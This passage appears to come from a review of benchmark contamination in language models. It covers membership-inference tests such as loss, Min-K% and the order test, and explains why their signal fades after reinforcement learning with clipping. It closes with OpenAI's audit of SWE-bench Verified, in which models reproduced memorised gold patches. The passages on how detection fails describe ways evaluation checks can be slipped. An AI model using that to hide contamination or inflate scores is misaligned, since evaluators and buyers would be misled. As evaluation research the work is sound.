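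There is strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen2.5's training data, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains from random rewards, and the review treats that question as open. Either way, a research group that tested its method only on Qwen and MATH-500 could draw a false general conclusion, even if it contaminated nothing itself. Leaked benchmarks can mislead researchers as well as buyers choosing a product, and a field may spend months developing a method that works on only one family of models. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on several families and on clean benchmarks.

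Some later work uses clean tests. *Seirênes* (2026) proposes a different reinforcement-learning method and reports that it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%. That contest took place 17 months after the model's release, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

### Problems with a date

A benchmark written to match an existing one, as GSM1k was written to match GSM8K, loses its value for detecting contamination once its questions are public. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing closed models still meant sending the questions to their developers, so the team held a few problems in reserve. Scale AI retired the GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, when the top model's score was 96.6%. The test files are now on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging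 Face. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets. A model that has trained on both GSM8K and GSM1k may do equally well on each, so the lack of a drop would no longer be evidence against contamination.

Some benchmarks therefore keep adding questions and record when each one appeared. Testers can then compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its release or its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, and LiveBench regularly adds questions in mathematics, coding and data analysis.

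Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each contest. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. To allow for a change in difficulty, they assumed that a model should match the same percentile of human contestants in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

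AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these gaps need the same check as those on GSM1k. If a model can reliably solve 70% of such problems and none of the others, the difference between its scores in two years has a standard error of about 12 points. A gap of 10 to 20 points for one model could be luck, but a gap of 40 could not. Finding a gap in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same two sets of problems, and one set may be harder for models even if both are equally hard for people.

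New contests can also include problems similar to existing ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems already online, though most were easy and did not affect the overall results. New contests also guard against contamination only for models released before them. GPT-5 led their table of 2025 contests with 91.3%, but it came out after those contests, so their site has to flag such scores.

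When dated programming tasks are set in several languages, the languages that are rare in training data can serve as a control. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its knowledge cutoff to 32.8% on later ones in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. It did not fall in OCaml or Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks had just been harder, scores in those languages should probably have fallen too, although they were already low. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two 2026 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost 16 and 13 points when testers altered familiar software tasks.

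Outside mathematics and programming, scores can drop on recent questions for reasons other than contamination. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99%, for Kimi-K2. Medical knowledge changes, so a model may fail on a new case because what it learned is out of date.

The most recent results from MathArena show little sign of contamination. The strongest models had become too good for its school competitions, so the site now takes its questions from new research papers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent". This is good evidence that the current ranking is sound, but it doesn't show that developers have become more careful, because the site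 replaces its final-answer questions every month and retires them after three, which leaves little time for them to get into training data.

Replacing test questions frequently has become cheap. A new edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of a reviewer's time, because a language model now finds suitable papers and drafts the questions. That model comes from OpenAI, whose GPT-6.1 Sol also leads the ranking with 80.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the questions for two recent editions of a test of false mathematical claims. Human reviewers check every item, and the answers come from published papers, but a company whose model drafts the questions receives them and the answers before its rivals.

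## Statistical tests for contamination, tried on reasoning models

A tester can look for signs that a model trained on the existing benchmark questions instead of writing new ones. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than similar new text. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from such signs whether a model trained on a particular text.

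### Loss and the least likely words

The simplest test uses the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model predicts the text well:

loss(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

This loss is the GSM1k team's measure of how familiar a text is to a model, with the sign reversed and the average taken over the text's N tokens instead of its characters. A low loss may mean that the model has seen the text, or only that the text is easy to predict.

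Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a refinement called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, and that a seen text contains fewer. Their score therefore averages only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i), summed over the E least likely tokens

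They found that k = 20 worked best. The table applies the test to a ten-token sentence with invented probabilities.

| | The | baker | sold | forty | loaves | before | noon | on | Friday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that has not seen the sentence | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Model that has seen it | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

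The least likely 20 percent of the ten tokens are "baker" and "forty" for both models. The natural logarithms of their probabilities are −6.2 and −4.6 for the first model, which average to a score of −5.4. For the second model they are −3.0 and −2.3, which gives −2.6. The scores differ by 2.8, while the losses, 2.3 and 1.3, differ by only 1.0.

A wider gap helps only if scores do not also vary more from text to text. Researchers therefore compare tests by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In Shi and colleagues' trial on five models, Min-K% averaged 0.72 and the loss test 0.67. Both did better on larger models and longer texts.

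Both tests require the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights. But major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to them for models accessed through their online services, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026).

### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions. A benchmark is usually a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model that was trained on the file may have memorised the order of the items.

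The tester computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, then repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. For a clean model, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top three 3% of the time. A tester who flags a model only when p is 0.05 or less will therefore flag a clean model at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's size or training. Loss-based tests offer no such guarantee, because they depend on a comparison with other texts.

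The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the items are numbered or duplicates are adjacent. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files had a non-arbitrary order. They ask benchmark designers to shuffle their items before publication and say that they did.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. A second version of the test therefore splits the file into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 items. For each block, it takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version can produce far smaller p-values, but its guarantee is only approximate for small samples.

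To see how much contamination the test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets, each planted between one and 100 times. The second version of the test gave p-values below one in ten billion for all seven sets planted at least ten times, but missed the three planted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. That many copies can matter, since four exposures raised the scores of Bordt and colleagues' similarly sized models by about 16 points.

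An audit of five open models on eight benchmarks found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest of its 38 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of the ARC science test. Two results below 0.05 would be normal in 38 tests of uncontaminated models. A standard correction for running many tests lowers the threshold to 0.0013, so the Mistral result is borderline.

The order test also requires token probabilities, and it detects only verbatim copies of a benchmark in its published order. It would miss rephrased questions, the source text the questions were based on, and single items scattered across web pages. Oren and colleagues expect it to catch accidental leaks but don't claim it would catch deliberate concealment.

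### When a test detects the date

Shi and colleagues needed some texts that were certainly in a model's training data and some that certainly were not. They took 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 and 394 on events from 2023 or later. The later articles could not have been in the training data of the models tested, but they also describe a different period, so a test could score well by detecting only that difference.

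*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple methods could reliably separate the "seen" texts from the "unseen" ones without using the model, and concluded that current evaluations of membership inference cannot be trusted. An updated version of the Wikipedia collection probably has the same flaw, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). The flaw may also affect Shi and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 had trained on many copyrighted books, because they set their threshold by comparing books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with books first published in 2023.

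Even with a fair comparison, the signal may be weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because a text that appears once in a huge training set has little effect on the model, and because seen and unseen texts share so many phrases that they are hard to tell apart.

Three newer methods pool weak signals from many items and judge a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried them on 25 models, and 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Each method failed in its own way:

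| Method | What it compares | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect items with similar items known to be unseen | It flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, for all three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on neither |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect items with machine-written imitations | With benchmark-sized data, it was right in 12 of 32 cases; always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 16 |
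| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without other items from the same dataset as context | It gave high scores to both halves of datasets of which the model had seen only one |

The false alarms on MMLU and DROP probably arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style. CoDeC cannot establish contamination because it cannot tell GSM8K's official training questions from its test questions, and training on the official training questions is legitimate, or at worst training on the test task.

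*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer way to evaluate such tests. It works only for open models whose developers have published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Text used in training just before a copy was saved comes from the same source as text used just after, so the two differ only in whether that copy had been trained on them.

### Contamination before reinforcement learning

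Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers typically make one by fine-tuning an existing model on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. A tester has the benchmark's questions and answers but not the developer's worked solutions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had each suspect model write eight solutions per question and ran most of their tests on those. They assumed that a model is more confident about questions it was trained on. The loss test on the questions alone reached an AUROC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

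The researchers used five mathematics benchmarks (OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) and one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. They split each one at random, trained on one half and held out the other for comparison. Both halves came from the same source, so the tests could not succeed by detecting a difference in topic or date.

In the first scenario, contamination occurs while an ordinary model is learning to reason. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean worked solutions and solutions to the leaked questions. The resulting model scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a version fine-tuned on the clean solutions alone. The team then trained the contaminated model on other, clean problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

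Five of the ten tests they tried performed close to chance from the start. One of these, which gives the model part of a problem to complete, had earlier exposed MATH-500 contamination in Qwen2.5. The table shows the other five tests. Max-K% averages over the most likely tokens instead of the least likely. LiRA and Ref compare the suspect model's probabilities with those of a second model trained on similar data, which an outsider may not have.

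| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ref | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The first three tests, which need no second model, averaged 0.73 at the start, 0.58 after 64 steps of reinforcement learning and 0.51 after 156 steps. Some advanced open reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning. LiRA's score also fell, but the test remained useful.

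These averages weight all six benchmarks equally, although each half of an AIME edition has only 15 problems, so few that chance alone can move an AUROC by 0.2. The decline is just as clear on OlympiadBench, which has 337 problems in each half. There, the AUROC for Min-K% fell from 0.69 to 0.49. When the team started from Llama 3.1 8B instead, the loss test's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in a shorter run and to near chance after 156 steps. LiRA's fell by more than it had with Qwen, from 0.87 to 0.64 in the shorter run.

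The leaked questions still raised the model's score after reinforcement learning on clean problems. The model scored 45.6%, five points more than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the model's score with that of a clean model that had no reinforcement learning.

### Why the signal fades

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to clipping, the limit on each training update that also featured in the dispute over random rewards. They compared training methods with and without it and measured the AUROC of the loss test after each:

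| Training after the contamination | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| RAFT++ (trains only on the model's correct answers) | 0.58 | 0.74 |

RAFT, a simpler method without clipping, left the AUROC at 0.78. Further fine-tuning on clean solutions did not hide the contamination either, so additional training alone does not explain the effect.

Their mathematical account concerns the gap that most of the tests rely on:

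G = average loss on unseen questions − average loss on seen questions

The averages cover only correct solutions. For one question, a small training step of size η changes the loss by approximately

Δ = −η × (average push per token) + η × Cov(loss, total push)

The "push" is how strongly the step raises the probability of a solution's tokens. The covariance is positive if solutions with low probability under the model get a stronger push. Correct solutions to unseen questions vary more, and some are very unlikely. Without clipping, the larger covariance on unseen questions roughly cancels their larger average push, so the gap remains. Clipping reduces the influence of the unlikely solutions and makes their part of the covariance negative, mostly on unseen questions. The loss on unseen questions then falls faster, and the gap closes.

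The derivation assumes a simplified model and relies on informal arguments about which terms are larger. It also assumes training on the benchmark questions themselves, but the experiment found fading after training on unrelated problems too. The comparison with and without clipping is therefore better evidence than the derivation.

Clipping is a standard way to keep training stable, and many developers use it for that reason alone. A laboratory that accidentally included test questions in its fine-tuning data could therefore remove most of the evidence of contamination without knowing it.

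### Contamination of models that already reason

In the second scenario, contamination comes at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason and trained them only on solutions to the leaked half of the questions.

| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | AUROC, loss test | AUROC, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
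| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8 | 69.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Two of the four models gained 9 points or more, yet LiRA averaged only 0.60 across all four. Wang and colleagues describe most of the tests as near random, which slightly understates how well the loss test and LiRA did on some models.

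The tests rely on a difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions, but here the models became more confident about both by similar amounts. Later training was not hiding the signal in this case. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, rather than simply memorising particular solutions. If so, some of the gain might be real skill at this kind of problem, as with Olmo 3's improvement on unseen MuSR questions, though greater confidence does not prove greater ability.

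### Newer tests

Several newer tests look for questions that leaked into the reinforcement learning itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such leaks did not significantly change scores after short training, but they might after longer training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning to a few paths. Its test, Self-Critique, checks for this narrowing and improves AUROC by up to 30% over older methods, which were close to chance.

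*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also looks for reasoning that has converged. Its trial included several public reasoning models and 300 problems absent from their reinforcement-learning data. *LaRA* (2026) examines a model's internal layers, so it needs access to the model's weights. Its trial used three open models, with only 30 known training problems for each.

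Such a leak can also show up in the scores. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers put 64 MATH-500 problems among 640 reinforcement-learning prompts for Qwen2-7B. After training, the model solved 17.0% of the leaked problems and 8.8% of comparable unseen ones, compared with a difference of less than a point before. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an error range of 1 to 16 points. Ordinary fine-tuning left a much clearer trace. The AUROC of the loss test rose from 0.49 to 0.66 after one pass through the leaked data and to 0.91 after two.

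Lau and colleagues devised a test for models that reveal no probabilities, using only the model's output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the correct next token, first without context and then after three similar texts from the same dataset. Context usually helps with unfamiliar text, but it can disrupt a memorised passage. The test therefore counts how often context turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and the reverse. Context changes the result at only about 10% of positions, so the method picks 16 promising positions per text. An audit of 100 texts needs at most 3,200 calls.

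On 11 open base models with known training data, the test reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for Min-K%. These figures measure how well each test separates whole datasets, so they are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who scored single questions. The unseen datasets were newer than the models, so the test may have picked up differences in date rather than contamination. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in topic or date would hardly explain why helpful context makes predictions worse. The test is closely related to CoDeC, so it may also fail to distinguish a benchmark's test questions from its training questions.

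The test did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between old benchmarks and new material. On all five models, MMLU looked no more familiar than texts from 2026, although it has been on the web for years. Lau and colleagues think that strong models predict such text so well without context that adding context would change few predictions. The method also requires the tester to start the model's reply, a feature some providers have withdrawn.

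### What a positive or negative result supports

A very low p-value in the order test is good evidence that the benchmark file was in the training data, if the file's published order was arbitrary. It does not show how the file got there or how much it raised the score. A positive result from a loss-based test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model finds the suspect questions more predictable than some other set. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) recommends first checking whether a program that reads only the text can tell the two sets apart. If it can, the comparison is unreliable. Six of the paper's own comparisons failed this check.

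A negative result means little unless the tester knows the test's power, its chance of detecting contamination that is there. Shihab and colleagues estimate the number of questions needed for 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate as

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

α is the share of the benchmark that leaked. The efficacy e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. The table calculates e from the average AUROC of Wang and colleagues' three simplest tests at each stage, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups.

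| AUROC | Efficacy e | Questions needed if all leaked | Questions needed if a tenth leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (before reinforcement learning) | 0.87 | 8 | 820 |
| 0.58 (after 64 steps) | 0.29 | 76 | 7,600 |
| 0.51 (after 156 steps) | 0.035 | 4,900 | 490,000 |

An AUROC of 0.58 is too low to judge a single question, but it could be enough to detect a fully leaked benchmark of a few hundred questions. At 0.51, even the 1,244 questions in all six benchmarks would be too few. These figures are rough and optimistic, because they assume that the tester already knows how unseen questions of the same kind score, and because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when it calls for small samples.

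A negative result on a reasoning model, at least from the simple tests, therefore provides almost no information. In the contamination game, the chance of detection p(c) may stay low even when contamination is high. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable basis for trusting a benchmark score, and Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more copies of their models from each stage of training. An auditor can also question a model directly about a benchmark, without using its output probabilities.

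### How often a flagged model is contaminated

A false-alarm rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of flagged models are contaminated. If π is the share of models that are contaminated, s the test's power and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged models that are contaminated is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an auditor tests 200 models, 20 of which are contaminated, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table compares a test with 80% power to one with 10% power, a plausible figure once the signal has faded.

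| | 80% power | 10% power |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated models flagged | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Clean models flagged | 9 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Share of flagged models that are contaminated | 64% | 18% |
| Share of unflagged models that are contaminated | 2.3% | 9.5% |

Even with the powerful test, more than a third of the flagged models would be uncontaminated. With the weak test, most would be, and a model that passed would be almost as likely to be contaminated as before the test (9.5% instead of 10%). The result also depends on how common contamination is. If 100 of the 200 models were contaminated, 94% of the powerful test's flags would be correct. Nobody can calculate how likely a real flagged model is to be contaminated, because the true share of contaminated models is unknown.

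Testing many benchmarks adds to the false alarms. A clean model that is given 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A stricter threshold can fix this where the signal is strong enough. If the auditor flagged a model only at p-values below 0.0001, the 180 clean models would produce about one false alarm in 55 audits. The order test can easily meet that threshold when a benchmark has leaked ten times in its published order, but not when it has leaked once.

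## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark withdrawn after an audit

In February 2026, OpenAI tested three AI models to see what they had memorized from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to create. It then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too.

### How a task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where open-source projects publish their code. Someone describes a bug or a missing feature in an "issue", and a developer resolves it with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new tests. The benchmark gives the model the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. The model must write its own change, or patch. The developer's patch is the reference solution, called the gold patch.

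The evaluator runs two sets of tests on the result. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model sees neither set, and its patch has to pass every test. The patch doesn't have to match the gold patch, so in principle a quite different solution can pass.

The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, 850 of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Many of the tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests checked details the issue didn't mention. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

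### A standard launch figure

SWE-bench Verified offered realistic tasks, automatic grading and a human check on quality, and developers soon regularly reported scores on it when they launched models. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic listed these scores alongside their other headline results. He also cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers, which found that companies routinely considered outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. The survey is more direct evidence of commercial influence than any available for Chatbot Arena, although it does not show how much weight companies gave the scores.

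The scores developers published at launch were never strictly comparable, because each developer chose its own scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, and some left out tasks that would not run on their systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, a range often wider than the gap between rival models.

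### What the engineers found

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

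The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on an implementation detail that the issue does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for extra functions that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The task is to make a diagram feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a working solution with a differently named helper fails before the tests start. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. The original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only one.

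The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. Flawed tests can make a task difficult, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws.

### Asking the models what they remember

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a parameter of that name had appeared "around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and the model added it. OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes, so the model could have learned the name without training on SWE-bench.

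To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its strategy after each reply, rewrite the tested model's instructions or supply the first words of the answer. After each turn, another model judged how much new, task-specific information the tested model had revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". In strong cases, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the tested model. OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples, one for each tested model.

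The GPT-5.2 example is a Django task in which a login queries the database even when the username is missing. The gold patch adds two lines that stop the login if either the username or the password is missing. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title, and GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the same two lines. The hint mentioned only the username, so the password condition is the stronger evidence of memorization.

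OpenAI describes this answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines in a different place. Django allows a program to identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the method looks for this when it receives no username. The gold patch checks for a missing username after that step, but GPT-5.2's version checks before it, so it would reject a login that supplied only an email address and password. GPT-5.2 labelled its answer approximate, and its patch as written might have failed the tests.

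GPT-5 questioned Claude Opus 4.5 about a fix to Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix removes a few lines that automatically convert one kind of data table into another. GPT-5 described the change and asked for the file, the function, the comment above the removed code and the code itself. Opus got the file and function right and reproduced the comment and all four lines of code word for word. But the fix only deletes these lines, so they were already in Astropy, and any model taking the test can read them in the repository it receives. The answer is good evidence that Opus trained on Astropy's code, but weak evidence that it knew the solution, since GPT-5's question had already mentioned stopping the conversion.

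The Gemini example is stronger because GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a Django task. The task is to fix a bug that lets usernames end in a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. Gemini reproduced both changes exactly, with the correct file and line numbers, but got the issue's title slightly wrong, writing "allows trailing newlines" instead of "allows trailing newline in usernames". Gemini must have trained on something that contained both the ID number and the fix. That could be a copy of the benchmark or the project's own GitHub page, since the number in a SWE-bench ID is the pull request number.

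All three answers could therefore have come from the source text, even if no one trained on the benchmark file. This matters more for judging the developers than for interpreting the score, because a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage wherever the fix appeared in its training data. OpenAI attributes the contamination to open-source repositories that many developers train on, and does not accuse its rivals of adding the benchmark on purpose. A developer could hardly avoid the problem by removing Django from its training data, because its customers want a model that can work with Django.

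OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the issue for "certain tasks", but does not say how many. It also does not report what the same questioning would extract about tasks too recent to have leaked, which would show how much a model can guess. An earlier study cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) made a similar comparison. Models correctly identified the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects and up to 53% for others. File names in a well-organised project are evidently easy to guess, so only the difference between the two figures suggests contamination.

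### Flawed tests reward memory

Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. A skilled programmer can solve a sound task without having seen the fix, but skill does not reveal that the pylint tests require the name `get_annotation`. A model that has trained on later versions of pylint may use that name anyway. If f is the share of flawed tasks, s a model's success rate on sound tasks and g its success rate on flawed ones, then

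score = (1 − f)s + fg

Suppose that the 82 tasks are the only flawed ones, so that f is 0.164, and that two models each solve 95% of the sound tasks. One was not trained on the fixes and passes 5% of the flawed tasks by luck, while the other has memorized enough to pass 40%. The first scores 80.2% and the second 86.0%. The models are equally good at programming, but the gap between their scores is about as large as the improvement in the best score over the six months before the audit. When models solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining difference in their scores comes from g.

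OpenAI's engineers had found 82 tasks flawed, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Vals AI, a testing company, runs every model with the same simple scaffold, and its leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists 16 models above that level. Claude Opus 5 came first, with 97.0% on 1 September 2026. It failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

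Memory is one explanation, but newer models may also be better at predicting what a project's developers would do, for example by following the naming habits in nearby code. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may have been more solvable than the engineers thought. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these explanations apply. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because the best models solve nearly all of it.

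Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation in its April 2026 system card (a safety and performance report) for a model called Mythos Preview. According to a set of notes titled *SWE-bench*, Anthropic estimated how likely each solution was to be memorised and dropped any task it flagged for any of the models it was comparing. At its reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of the lead remained. However, some results were consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised a few hard problems that the older models could not solve. Such a filter can also miss a memorised fix that the model has rewritten, and Anthropic has a stake in the result.

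### Scores on newer tasks

Testers can check coding scores against tasks with known dates, as they do in mathematics. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard run by researchers at the cloud company Nebius, continually adds new GitHub issues and marks results that include tasks older than the model. Its February 2026 edition has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. The table compares its results with those of Vals AI on Verified, with scores in percent and differences in percentage points.

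| Model | Verified | Tasks from February 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 64.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 19.6 |
| GLM-5 | 71.4 | 62.8 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2 | 57.4 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6 | 33.3 | 0.3 |

Most of the models did much worse on the recent tasks, but unlike GSM1k's questions, these tasks were not matched in difficulty to the older set. SWE-rebench warns that its scores may be lower than those on Verified because it gathers tasks automatically and cannot guarantee that each one is solvable or well described. The two sites also use different scaffolds and may run the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

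A model's SWE-rebench score can change between editions by more than most of the gaps in the table. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. Contamination of Verified cannot explain this difference, because both sets of tasks were new. In February, SWE-rebench also dropped its limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began giving models the names of functions that the tests call. Giving models the function names removes the kind of obstacle found in the pylint task.

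Scores also depend on which tasks happen to be chosen. For a model that solves 65% of 57 tasks, this produces a standard error of 6.3 points. SWE-rebench reports a margin of only 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but that covers the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The 20 highest entries on its February list are within 7.3 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

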